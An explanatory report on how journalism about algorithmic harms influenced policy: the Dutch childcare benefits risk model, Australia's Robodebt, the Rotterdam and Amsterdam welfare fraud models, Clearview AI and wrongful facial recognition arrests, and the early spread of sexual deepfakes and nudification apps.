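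The tax authority had used the model since 2013 to score applications for the benefit. It had built the model by comparing past applications that staff had classed as correct or incorrect. The model scored each new application on several dozen risk factors, with higher scores for those that more closely resembled past incorrect ones. The authority approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to a civil servant, who could not see the reasons for the score. The authority stopped payments on those applications during the review.

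One of the factors was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The government told Amnesty that this did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty replied, convincingly, that scoring people partly on whether they are Dutch is scoring them partly on nationality.

Staff also discriminated without using the model. After a fraud alert concerning 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they searched their databases and investigated all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality.

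The cabinet fell before parliament looked closely at the model. In February 2021, an MP told DutchNews.nl (2021) that the previous year's questions had been about who knew what and when, and that "we haven't really looked under the bonnet". In October, Amnesty still called the model an underreported part of the affair.

Later accounts often give the algorithm a larger role. *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023) puts it at the centre of the policy under which the tax authority mistook about 26,000 people for deliberate cheats. The evidence for such a central role is thin. Amnesty did not attribute all the harm to the model, and the reporters who later examined Rotterdam's fraud software considered the extent of the model's role unclear. Parents faced the same repayment rules whether the model or a civil servant had picked them out. The €3,000 rule did a great deal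 of damage and did not depend on AI. Describing the affair as an algorithm scandal made it useful to people drafting rules for AI, but drew attention away from the benefit law.

The press also had some responsibility for the policy, having helped to put benefit fraud on the policy agenda before it helped to draw policymakers' attention to the victims of fraud control. In 2013 Dutch media reported on Bulgarians who travelled to the Netherlands to claim benefits and then left, and politicians demanded tougher checks. A second parliamentary inquiry reported in 2024. Its remit included discriminatory risk profiles and parliament's own conduct, according to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service*. The inquiry blamed MPs and the press for creating hype, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which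 ruined lives* (2024). Amnesty dates the harsher enforcement to 2011, so the 2013 stories can only have strengthened an existing policy.

Within days of the committee's report, the government offered at least €30,000 in compensation to every parent wrongly accused of fraud. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that delays and a complicated procedure would leave some parents waiting years for the money. By October 2024, the government had recognised almost 38,000 people as affected, according to NL Times. In June 2026, the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the parents paid had not been victims, and that the ministry had ignored officials' warnings. NRC relied on seven closely involved sources and on internal emails and memos, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). At €30,000 each, the mistaken payments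 would total at least €600 million. If NRC is right, the number of people compensated is a poor measure of how many the tax authority harmed.

### Robodebt

Centrelink, the Australian benefits agency, bases each fortnight's payment on what the person earned in that fortnight, while the tax office records income by the year. In July 2016 the government launched a program, soon known as Robodebt, that compared the two agencies' income records. *Debt by design* (Whiteford, 2021) explains that the program went wrong when the records disagreed and the person did not supply details, because it then assumed that they had earned the same amount every fortnight.

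Suppose a woman is unemployed for the first half of the year, then finds a job paying A$2,000 a fortnight and earns A$26,000 over the remaining 13 fortnights. While out of work, she correctly reports no earnings and receives A$500 a fortnight in benefits. The program divides A$26,000 by 26 and treats her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year. If, to simplify the real rules, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, an income of A$1,000 would reduce it by A$450, to A$50. Centrelink therefore bills her A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights she was out of work, a total of A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

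Averaging is accurate only for people whose income never changes, and benefit recipients are especially unlikely to have such incomes. Many were students or had casual jobs, and about half of Australia's casual workers had pay that varied from one pay period to the next. Before Robodebt, staff examined each discrepancy and asked employers for records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from six years earlier. Cases rose from 20,000 in one financial year to nearly 800,000 in the next.

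Christopher Knaus of Guardian Australia broke the story in the mainstream press just before Christmas 2016, according to Inside Story, and reported the cases of people who had received the letters. Over the New Year weekend, a group of volunteers set up #NotMyDebt, a website and social media campaign. RealKM (2019) names Lyndsey Jackson as its main organiser and quotes the site's description of averaging as "simple, but stupid". Many of the volunteers were mothers who had taken time out of work, and Jackson told SBS that she taught dozens of women web development (*Meet the regional mums taking on the government's automated debt recovery scheme*). The volunteers worked with Asher Wolf, a freelance journalist who had noticed anxious conversations about the letters on Reddit.

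#NotMyDebt published 1,231 accounts. It was an early *reader-sourced collection*, a set of harm accounts gathered from members of the public who contact reporters or answer a call for experiences. Such a collection cannot show how common a harm is, because people with a grievance are the ones who write in. The site had about one account for every 300 people who eventually got a refund. But hundreds of strangers were describing the same faulty sum, and anyone with a payslip could check it. That made the accounts much stronger evidence than the same number of unrelated complaints would have been.

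Officials responded to the coverage within weeks. An independent MP who had received more than 100 complaints asked the Commonwealth Ombudsman to investigate, and the Senate opened an inquiry in February 2017. The later Royal Commission produced unusually direct evidence that news coverage helped to start an inquiry. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* notes that a director in the Ombudsman's office proposed an investigation in January 2017 partly because of media coverage.

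Rachelle Miller, media adviser to the minister responsible, Alan Tudge, later testified that Guardian Australia's stories had not worried his office much, because it expected criticism from left-leaning outlets. According to Crikey, she said the prime minister became unhappy only once other outlets took up the story. Tudge's office then placed stories about welfare cheating in friendlier newspapers, and he gave *The Australian* a fifteen-page dossier on 52 people with debts whom the media had mentioned. The wider coverage made the government pay more attention to the problem, which it at first treated as one of publicity.

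In 2017 the legal scholar Terry Carney, then a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled five times that Centrelink could not enforce a debt based only on annual income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the government neither appealed the rulings nor stopped the program. The Senate committee recommended a pause, but the program continued. RealKM credits campaigns in which #NotMyDebt took part with some gains, such as the withdrawal of tens of thousands of debts from debt collectors and the abandonment of plans to extend the scheme to pensioners. Its account is sympathetic and does not separate #NotMyDebt's influence from that of unions, lawyers and MPs.

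Legal challenges ended Australia's Robodebt scheme. In February 2019, Victoria Legal Aid challenged a debt of more than A$3,700 against Madeleine Masterton, a former student. Centrelink cut the debt to about A$600 within a week and then dropped it, which prevented a ruling. Victoria Legal Aid's second client, Deanna Amato, had learned of her debt of just over A$3,200 when the government took her tax refund. Once her case began, Centrelink asked her employers for records and recalculated the debt at A$1.48. The government conceded a week before the hearing, and in November 2019 the Federal Court declared the income averaging behind her debt unlawful. A class action followed and ended a year later in a settlement that included A$721 million in refunds to 373,000 people, A$112 million in compensation and A$398 million in cancelled debts.

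Calls to Legal Aid about Robodebt rose sharply from 2016, and people who receive a large bill they don't understand have reason to call a lawyer even if they haven't seen any press coverage. So a court would probably have stopped the scheme eventually without any reporting. The press and #NotMyDebt got the issue into parliament much sooner and showed recipients that they were not alone, but the program still continued for almost three more years.

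It took a change of government to get a Royal Commission, which Labor had promised in opposition and set up in August 2022 after winning that year's election. The commission could compel officials to testify and hand over documents, so it established what they had known, which reporters had only been able to guess at. In early 2016 a compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, had warned in writing that staff were being asked to raise debts where none existed. The final report, released in July 2023, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", words that Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The commission's report also condemned the government's use of the media against people who had complained.

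The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC, 2026) found that two of the six people referred to it over Robodebt had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One of them, the former senior official Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's 2017 investigation, according to Kate Chaney's *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026). Media coverage had helped to prompt that investigation.

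Scimex's *From 'cheats' to 'victims'* summarises an analysis of 42 articles, which found that coverage mostly presented recipients as cheats in 2016, but presented them as victims in 2023 and was much more likely to quote them. The sample is small, and because the first critical stories appeared only days before the end of 2016, the analysis mostly compares coverage before the exposé with coverage after the scheme collapsed.

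### Inside Rotterdam's fraud model

Reporters did not have the software in either scandal. To get such software, Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom based in the Netherlands, and its partners filed more than 100 freedom of information requests in a dozen countries (Lighthouse Reports, 2023). Of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam handed over its working model.

Rotterdam had used the model since 2017 to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked each year. An investigation could mean a document check or a home visit in which officials reportedly counted toothbrushes. The model had 315 inputs, including age, gender, language, relationships and caseworkers' comments on a person's appearance. It combined 500 small decision trees, each with up to nine questions and built to correct the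 errors of the trees before it.

Rotterdam refused to release the model's training data and sent charts summarising it instead. The reporters found the individual records, without names, in the code behind the charts, where the city had left them by accident. They kept the records for the analysis after consulting privacy experts and lawyers, and planned to delete them after publication.

This let them run two kinds of test. They compared the scores of actual groups, such as men and women. They also made copies of the whole dataset that differed in only one respect, for instance with everyone a man in one copy and a woman in the other, and ran both through the model. Any difference in the scores then had to come from gender itself. They counted the top tenth of scores as flagged. Lighthouse Reports gives these results:

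| Comparison | How likely a flag was, relative to the second group |
|---|---|
| Poor Dutch and good Dutch, all else equal | about 2.2 times |
| Women and men, all else equal | 1.25 times |
| People with and without money problems, as they were in the data | more than 2 times |
| Invented profiles: a migrant mother and a single Dutch man | more than 5 times |

These figures show which people the model scored as high-risk, but not whether those scores were accurate. The city withheld the record of who had broken the rules, so the reporters could not calculate false positive rates as ProPublica had done for COMPAS. If people with money problems broke the rules more often, even an accurate model would give them higher scores. Lighthouse acknowledged this, but pointed out that recorded violations also depend on whom the city had investigated.

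A stronger criticism is that the model's scores for young people were based on very little data. Age was by far the most important input, and the model gave young people higher scores. But the training data included only 52 people under 27, where a representative sample would have had about 880.

Rotterdam's algorithm also predicted poorly. The city's own evaluation found it 50% more accurate than picking people at random, a poor result for a system that used 315 pieces of information about each person. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the results for Lighthouse, called it "essentially random guessing", which slightly overstates the case.

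Rotterdam had already suspended the model when the investigation was published. The city did so in 2021, after auditors found that citizens could not tell whether the model had flagged them and that some inputs could lead to biased results, according to the story Lighthouse produced with the magazine WIRED, on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's site. Yet van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes write in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that Rotterdam discontinued the model in 2023, after the Lighthouse report. This mistake gives journalists credit that belongs mostly to auditors. The reporters added public evidence of how such a model treats people, which the city accepted as valid.

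### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair one

In January 2023 Lighthouse asked Amsterdam for similar material, and the city complied at once. Amsterdam was developing a model to decide which welfare applications needed investigating. It wanted fewer investigations, more of them justified, and no bias against vulnerable groups. The benefits affair probably influenced those aims, since it was still national news while the city was working on the model. Lighthouse published its findings in 2025 with *MIT Technology Review* and *Trouw*.

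The model had only 15 inputs, none of which was gender, nationality or another protected characteristic. According to Lighthouse Reports, the city tested it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, without consequences for the applicants. Amsterdam's chosen standard of fairness was that the model should wrongly flag an equal share of each group. The first version failed, wrongly flagging 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. By another reasonable measure, the model was biased against Dutch applicants, because flags on them were more often mistaken. Measures of fairness had conflicted in the same way for COMPAS.

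The city then gave more weight in the training data to past applicants with a Western nationality who had needed investigating and to those with a non-Western nationality who had not. On the test applications, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared.

When the city used the model on real applications from June to August 2023, the bias reappeared in the opposite direction, with Dutch applicants now more likely than non-Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The model also led to more investigations without finding noticeably more applications that deserved one. A badly chosen threshold would explain the extra investigations, but Lighthouse could not fully explain the reversal. Chance may have played some part, since the trial lasted only three months. The city shelved the project in November 2023.

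Privacy law prevented Amsterdam from sharing applicants' records, so the city ran the reporters' tests itself and gave them the totals. The reporters had to trust these figures, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. They saw no sign of tampering. The figures show that the caseworkers whom the model was meant to replace were also biased, and were more likely to investigate women by mistake than men.

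The reporting did not affect Amsterdam's decision to stop, which came a year and a half before publication. It is useful for policy because it documents a careful attempt that failed. A rule that only requires a city to test for bias before using a model would not have caught this problem, because Amsterdam did test and the results looked good.

### What governments changed

The Dutch government's clearest policy response was greater openness about its software. In the January 2021 debate on the committee's report, MPs called for a public register of the algorithms the government used. Amsterdam and Helsinki had launched city registers the previous September, so the scandal gave national backing to an existing idea. In December 2021 the new coalition promised an algorithm supervisor. The national register opened a year later, and entries were voluntary at first. The supervisor began work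 in January 2023 as a unit of the Data Protection Authority, mainly coordinating other regulators. Amnesty had asked for more, including a ban on using nationality in risk scores and mandatory human rights assessments.

The European Union's AI Act lists sensitive uses of AI that it classes as *high-risk*. Systems with these uses must meet special requirements, such as human oversight, record-keeping and data quality checks. The list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits.

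That description fits the Dutch affair closely, but the affair may not have produced it. The European Commission's proposal, published in April 2021, had public benefits on the list. It came three months after the Dutch cabinet resigned and six months before Amnesty's report, but officials had begun work on the text well before the resignation. In February 2020, a court in The Hague had struck down SyRI, a different Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, in a case brought by campaign groups. Benefits would very probably have been on the list without the reporting by *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws.

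The affair's influence is easier to trace after that. In June 2022, while the European Parliament was considering the Act, some of its members put a formal question to the Commission entitled "The Dutch childcare benefit scandal, institutional racism and algorithms". Amnesty campaigned alongside other groups for a stronger Act, and was still citing its Dutch report in a press release after the Act came into force in 2024. Parliament secured a requirement, absent from the original proposal, that public bodies assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. Amnesty had recommended something similar in 2021, although many other organisations wanted the same thing.

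It is still uncertain how far the list extends, because a model that only selects people for investigation does not itself grant or withdraw benefits. David Nolan of Amnesty told Computer Weekly that it was difficult to say how the Act would classify a Swedish welfare system of this kind. The Act would probably not have covered Robodebt at all, because its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Yet Robodebt, which used simple arithmetic, was the more harmful of the two scandals when measured by the number of false debts.

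Australia has been slower to write new rules. The Royal Commission recommended a legal framework for automated decisions in government and a body to monitor them. The government accepted this and held a consultation, but in March 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent MP, was still calling for stronger regulation. From 10 December 2026, a separate reform of privacy law will require organisations, including federal agencies, to disclose certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. Disclosure would have helped people understand Robodebt but would not have stopped it by itself.

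The EU's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force six days earlier and postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The duties for the listed uses, including benefits, will now begin on 2 December 2027, almost seven years after the Dutch cabinet resigned. Those for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws will begin on 2 August 2028.

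The delay covers every high-risk use. The technical standards that organisations need in order to comply were late, and companies had lobbied for more time, so the delay alone does not show that Europe forgot the affair. But lawmakers could still act quickly on a harm that was in the news. The same amendment banned nudification apps, the subject of a more recent scandal, and that ban took effect within about four months.

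Attention to the two welfare scandals has lasted a long time, but it has mostly focused on the people involved. In 2026 Dutch newspapers were still investigating compensation, and Australian officials were still facing findings about their conduct in 2017. Rules for future systems were easier to postpone because no comparable group of victims was waiting for them. Governments have kept using automated welfare systems, and Amnesty International (2026) lists examples in Denmark, France and the Netherlands. Until at least December 2027, a European city can run a model like Rotterdam's without meeting the Act's high-risk duties, although data protection and equality law still apply.

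## Clearview AI and wrongful arrests by facial recognition

Facial recognition software compares a photograph of an unknown person with a collection of known faces and lists the closest matches. American police forces began using it in the early 2000s, first on mugshots and later on driver's licence photographs. In 2020 Kashmir Hill, a technology reporter at *The New York Times*, published two reports about it. The first, in January, was about Clearview AI, a small New York company that had collected photographs of faces from the open internet and was selling searches of them to the police. This affected almost anyone with a photograph online, though few would ever notice. The second, in June, was about Robert Williams, whom Detroit police had arrested for a theft he did not commit. The arrest affected only Williams and his family, but it harmed them seriously.

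### How Clearview built its database

The best public description of Clearview's method is in *Joint investigation of Clearview AI, Inc* (2021), by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and three other Canadian regulators. A program called a crawler visits public web pages and saves every image that contains a face, along with the page's title and address. This automatic collection is called scraping. A neural network then turns each face into a vector, a list of 512 numbers, so that two photographs of the same person should produce similar lists. When a police officer uploads a picture, the software calculates its vector, compares it with every stored vector and shows the closest images, each with a link to the page it came from.

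Clearview's database held more than three billion images at the time of the Canadian inquiry and holds more than 70 billion now. The company did not ask the people in them for consent. It argued that the images were public and that it was essentially running a search engine.

A database of this size is more likely to contain the person the police want, but it also contains more people who look like them. Suppose the software mistakes a stranger for the wanted person once in every 100 million comparisons. Police searching 100,000 local mugshots would get a false match about once in a thousand searches. If they searched three billion images, they would get about 30 false matches every time. Clearview advertised accuracy of 99% or more, and a panel it commissioned reported 100%, but such a figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many faces the software searched and how often the right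 person was among them.

### Hill's report of January 2020

The story began in November 2019 with a tip from Freddy Martinez, according to WHYY's *Face Recognition and What it Means for Our Privacy*. Martinez, a researcher, had requested records about facial recognition from police forces and received a legal memo that Clearview's lawyer had written for potential police customers. Campaigners therefore had part of the evidence before the press did. The company avoided Hill at first, so she asked officers who had the app to search for her face. Clearview noticed, and its representatives phoned some of the officers to ask whether they were talking to the media.

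Hill had strong evidence that police used Clearview, because officers told her they did and described cases they had solved with it. Her evidence of how widely they used it was weaker, because the figure of more than 600 law enforcement agencies came from Clearview, which did not provide a list. Within six weeks, a leaked client list showed accounts at about 2,200 organisations in 27 countries, though some accounts belonged to private companies or were free trials.

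New Jersey's attorney general told the state's prosecutors to stop using Clearview within a week of the story. More than 40 civil rights and technology groups cited the story in a letter asking a federal privacy board to suspend the government's use of facial recognition. Neither the board nor Congress imposed a ban.

The Canadian regulators opened their investigation in February 2020. Their report cites Hill's article, which had revealed the company, as a source for the allegations that prompted the investigation. It also cites stories by the CBC and the *Toronto Star* confirming that Canadian police were among Clearview's users, which gave the regulators a domestic case.

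Clearview left the Canadian market in July 2020, while the investigation was still open. In February 2021, the regulators concluded that Clearview had broken federal and provincial privacy law and should delete its images of people in Canada. Clearview disagreed and called any harm hypothetical. British Columbia, Alberta and Quebec issued binding orders against the company that December. Its only paying customer in Canada had been the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), which had also broken the law, according to EPIC's *Canadian Privacy Commissioner Finds RCMP Use of Clearview AI Facial Recognition Violated* (2021).

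### Fines in Europe and a lawsuit in Illinois

In May 2021, privacy groups filed complaints against Clearview in five European countries, as Euronews' *European privacy groups challenge facial scan firm Clearview* (2021) reported. Authorities in all five, and later in the Netherlands, found that Clearview had breached data protection law, though Austria's did not fine the company. They needed no new legislation because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British counterpart were already in force.

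| Country | Year | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 | €20 million, and €5.2 million more in 2023 for failing to comply |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million |

Collecting the fines has been much harder, because Clearview has no office or assets in the EU for the authorities to seize. In October 2025 noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers, arguing that they had ignored the EU's fines and bans. Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří* treats the case as a test of whether Europe can enforce the GDPR and concludes that enforcement is going badly.

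In Britain the company did contest its fine. A tribunal cancelled it in 2023 because it found that Clearview served only foreign police and security agencies, but a higher tribunal sided with the regulator in 2025. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Court of Appeal scheduled a three-day hearing for October 2026, more than four years after the fine.

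Illinois also had a suitable law, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which requires companies to get consent before they collect a scan of someone's face and lets individuals sue. The first class action came four days after Hill's article. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) brought its own case in May 2020 and settled it two years later. Clearview agreed to stop selling its database to most private companies nationwide and to stop serving police in Illinois for five years, but it could still sell to police in the other 49 states.

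The class actions have gone less well for the people in the photographs. *Take It at Face Value*, in the *University of Miami Law Review*, explains that Clearview could not afford large damages, so under a settlement of June 2024 it would pay with a 23% stake in itself. People who had sued over the scraping would thus have profited if the company did well. A federal appeals court set the settlement aside in July 2026. The judges accepted payment in shares and the lack of any order to stop scraping, but found fault with the settlement process, according to *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2026), a summary by the Illinois State Bar Association.

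Without Hill's report, these cases would almost certainly have started later, because people can't complain about a company they don't know exists. But Clearview would probably have become known soon anyway, because Martinez had the memo, hundreds of police officers had the app, and a client list leaked the following month.

### The European ban on untargeted scraping

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases through "untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV footage". This closely describes what Clearview does. The Act does not name the company, but other parliamentary records do.

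Members of the European Parliament wrote to the EU's data protection board about Clearview in the months after the story. The board replied in June 2020 that police use of such a service in the EU would probably be unlawful. The Commission's proposal for the AI Act, published in April 2021, did not include scraping in its list of prohibited practices. In October 2021 Parliament passed a resolution on AI in criminal justice that named Clearview, described its three billion pictures and called for a ban on police use of private facial recognition databases. Parliament added a scraping ban to its version of the Act in June 2023. The ban remained in the Act after negotiations with the member states and has applied since 2 February 2025.

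Few other AI rules have such a well-documented connection to a news story. Welfare benefits were on the Act's high-risk list from the start, whereas the scraping ban was added after Parliament had spent three years discussing Clearview. But the connection has gaps. The resolution was about what the police may use, while the Act regulates how anyone may build a database. By 2023 members could also draw on the findings of several data protection authorities and on German reporting from July 2020 about PimEyes, a face search engine open to the public. PimEyes alone might have led to a similar clause, though perhaps later.

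The ban will probably have little effect on Clearview, because Italy, Greece and France had already ruled its scraping illegal and the company had not complied. The ban is more likely to deter a European start-up from copying Clearview. It also does not affect searches of mugshots or driver's licences, such as the one that led Detroit police to Robert Williams.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

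In October 2018 someone stole five watches worth $3,800 from a Shinola store in Detroit, according to Criminal Legal News' *From Detroit*. The state police ran a blurry still from the security video through their facial recognition software, which matched it to an old driver's licence photograph of Williams. Detectives showed a security contractor a line-up of six photographs that included this one. She picked Williams, though she had seen the theft only on video.

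Police arrested him outside his home in January 2020, in front of his wife and two small daughters, and held him for nearly 30 hours, according to the ACLU's *Wrongfully Arrested Because Face Recognition Can’t Tell Black People Apart* (2020). During questioning he held the picture from the store next to his own face, and the detectives could see that the two men were different. Nobody had asked him where he was at the time of the theft. He later found a video he had posted from his car that evening on his way home from work.

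Hill's account appeared on 24 June 2020. The ACLU, which had taken the case after Williams's wife contacted it, filed a complaint with the Detroit police the same day, which the *Times* was the first to report, according to the ACLU. Williams also published an opinion piece in *The Washington Post* that day. Protess and colleagues had described this kind of coordination between reporters and reformers, though here a campaign group took the place of a legislator's staff.

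The county prosecutor apologised within days. Detroit's police chief, James Craig, defended the technology as a source of leads but estimated that, used alone, it would identify the wrong person about 96% of the time. Other cases soon came to light. Police in New Jersey had wrongly arrested Nijeer Parks in February 2019, and Detroit police had wrongly arrested Michael Oliver that July. Williams was therefore at least the third person wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match, although his case was the first to become widely known.

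### What the Williams story did not cause

Three large companies limited their sales of facial recognition in June 2020, before the Williams case became public. The case therefore could not have prompted their decisions, though later accounts sometimes link the two.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2018 | *Gender Shades*, a study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, finds far higher error rates for darker-skinned women in commercial software that guesses gender |
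| May 2019 | San Francisco bans the use of facial recognition by its police and other city agencies |
| 18 January 2020 | Hill's report on Clearview |
| 25 May 2020 | A Minneapolis police officer murders George Floyd |
| 8 June 2020 | IBM says it no longer offers general-purpose facial recognition |
| 10 June 2020 | Amazon suspends police use of its software for a year, and later extends the suspension indefinitely |
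| 11 June 2020 | Microsoft says it will not sell to US police until there is a federal law |
| 24 June 2020 | Hill's report on Williams; Boston's council votes for a ban the same day |

The companies acted during the protests over Floyd's murder, after two years of pressure from researchers and campaigners. Reporters played some part by publicising *Gender Shades* and an ACLU test in which Amazon's software matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots, but they did not produce those findings. The Clearview report may have added to the pressure, although Clearview was a competitor and none of the three companies was accused of building a database like Clearview's.

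None of the companies behind Detroit's software made a similar promise. The city's supplier was DataWorks Plus, a much smaller firm that used algorithms from NEC and Rank One Computing. In September 2020, three months after the story, Detroit's council voted to extend the city's contract with DataWorks.

### Detroit's new police rules

Detroit had already restricted facial recognition to violent crimes and home invasions in September 2019. That rule would have prevented the search for a watch thief that led to Williams, but it was adopted after the search. It also did not address how detectives treated a match. In February 2023 they arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking, after a match and a photo line-up much like the one in the Williams case.

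Williams sued in 2021. In a June 2024 settlement, Detroit paid him $300,000 and accepted rules that a federal court can enforce for four years. Police may not arrest anyone solely because of a match, or put a matched person in a photo line-up without independent evidence linking that person to the crime. The city also had to review the cases since 2017 in which officers used the technology to get an arrest warrant.

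A false match can mislead witnesses as well as police, as the ACLU of Georgia explains, and the line-up rule addresses this problem. Facial recognition finds people who resemble the suspect, so a witness who sees one of them among five random faces is likely to choose that person. The witness's choice then looks like a second piece of evidence, although it reflects the same resemblance that produced the match.

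A lawsuit produced these rules, and the ACLU would probably have sued without the article, since it was already representing Williams when the article appeared. The article mainly gave other cities and legislators a case they could cite by name. The ACLU's headline presented the problem as racial bias in the software, and there was good evidence for that. In 2019 the US standards agency, NIST, found that many algorithms produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Black and Asian people as for white people. But the settlement barely deals with the software. Even a program that was equally accurate across racial groups would produce lookalikes, and the police would still have had to ask Williams for his alibi.

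### Arrests without other evidence

In January 2025 *The Washington Post* published an investigation into how police treat facial recognition matches, using records from 23 departments that kept detailed ones. *Facial recognition systems are flawed and biased* (Lazzaro, 2025), a summary of the findings in *Fortune*, reports that 15 departments in 12 states had arrested people with no evidence against them other than a match. Some officers had called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

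The *Post* also examined the eight wrongful arrests then known. Police had not checked alibis in six, had failed to collect key evidence in five and had ignored evidence pointing to someone else in two. Seven of the eight people were Black. Biased software could explain this, but so could mugshot collections in which Black people are overrepresented. Biometric Update notes that the most accurate algorithms now show very small differences between groups in NIST's tests. But a police department may not use one of those algorithms, and a grainy still from a shop camera is harder to match than a test photograph.

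The records came from departments that keep them, so 15 out of 23 is not an estimate for the whole country. But the investigation gives much broader evidence of police practice than the Williams case does. Police had long responded to such cases by saying that a match is only a lead. The *Post* showed that in many places officers ignored this written rule.

The number of known cases had grown to more than a dozen by June 2026, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) describes a woman who spent six months in jail after police in North Dakota, a state she had never visited, matched her to a bank fraud. The match reportedly came from Clearview. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) found that a wrongful arrest in Jacksonville,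 Florida, cost a father $45,000 and led to a court-ordered separation from his daughter.

Courts have begun to give legal force to the police's own rule that a facial recognition match is only a lead. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let Alain Vizcay Osorio sue the detective who had arrested him for cheque fraud. The judge wrote that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The detective's department already had the rule as policy. The ruling does not bind other courts and came before any trial of the facts, but it exposes an officer to personal liability, which a department's policy does not.

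The United States still has no federal law on police use of facial recognition, and Lazzaro notes that Virginia and New Orleans have reversed their bans. The EU's AI Act will forbid police from making decisions with adverse legal effects based solely on a match from recorded images. That rule is one of the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems, which now take effect in December 2027.

Use of the technology has grown. Clearview reported more than a million police searches in 2022 and twice as many in 2023. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement signed a $9.2 million contract with the company in 2025. Cushing and Masnick report on the blog Techdirt that, according to a document leaked to the news site 404 Media in 2026, officials across the agency have access to facial recognition apps. Nobody knows how many American police departments use the technology, because most do not have to report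 it.

### Why most false matches stay hidden

A wrongful arrest leaves a booking record and a person who knows the police made a mistake. The public will learn that facial recognition was involved only if that person finds out about the match, has a good alibi, and then finds a lawyer or reporter who takes an interest. Discovering the match is difficult when police reports attribute the identification to "investigative means" and prosecutors don't have to disclose the search. Innocent people who plead guilty to get out of jail are left out of counts of wrongful arrests. People whose records a judge orders erased may be left out too, because erasing the record also removes the evidence.

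Most false matches never lead to an arrest. An officer may look at the list of candidates, see that the first is too old and the second lives 2,000 miles away, and dismiss both. Those two people will never know they were suspects. Police question, watch or search others because of a match and then leave them alone. These people may remember the encounter but have no reason to connect it with facial recognition.

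If Craig's estimate of 96% was even roughly right, false matches must far outnumber false arrests. The dozen or so known arrests are therefore little evidence of how often the software is wrong, and better evidence of what happens when officers fail to check its matches. The successes Clearview advertises are just as selective, because the company has no reason to publicise searches that led police to the wrong person. A department could work out its own error rate by recording every search and what officers did next, but according to Lazzaro few keep such records.

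## Sexual deepfakes, from the first reports in 2017 to the EU ban of 2026

A sexual deepfake is a realistic image or video, made with AI, that shows a real person naked or in a sex act. In December 2017 Samantha Cole, a reporter at Vice's technology site Motherboard, described a pornographic video with the face of the actor Gal Gadot on a performer's body. A Reddit user called "deepfakes" had made it with free software and pictures from the internet. The video was on a public forum, so Cole could find it without a leak or data analysis. Yet the United States took more than seven years to pass a federal law on such images, and the EU took almost nine to ban the tools that make them.

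### From face-swapping to nudification

The first deepfakes came from a neural network trained on many pictures of two people, a performer in a video and a celebrity. One part of the network, the encoder, learned to reduce any face to a short list of numbers describing its expression and angle. Two other parts, the decoders, each learned to redraw one person's face from those numbers. To make a fake, the software encoded the performer's face in every frame and redrew it with the celebrity's decoder.

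404 Media's *The Taylor Swift Deepfakes Disaster Threatens to Change the Internet* reports that making a sexual deepfake at first took thousands of pictures of the victim, powerful hardware and a lot of patience. Most victims were therefore famous. In January 2018, Reddit users released FakeApp, which automated the work, according to Vice's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women’s Bodies*. Some users were soon sharing fakes of their high school girlfriends.

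DeepNude, an app released in 2019, needed only one photograph of a woman to replace her clothes with an invented naked body. Its maker withdrew it a day after Cole wrote about it, but copies spread. Today's "nudification" apps do the same with modern image generators, and many also make videos. Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that at least two of the biggest sites send users' photographs to a model labelled Qwen, which the Chinese company Alibaba lets anyone download.

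### Why national law was slow

The harm was well documented by 2019. That year the research company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and classed 96% of them as non-consensual pornography. The pornographic videos depicted only women.

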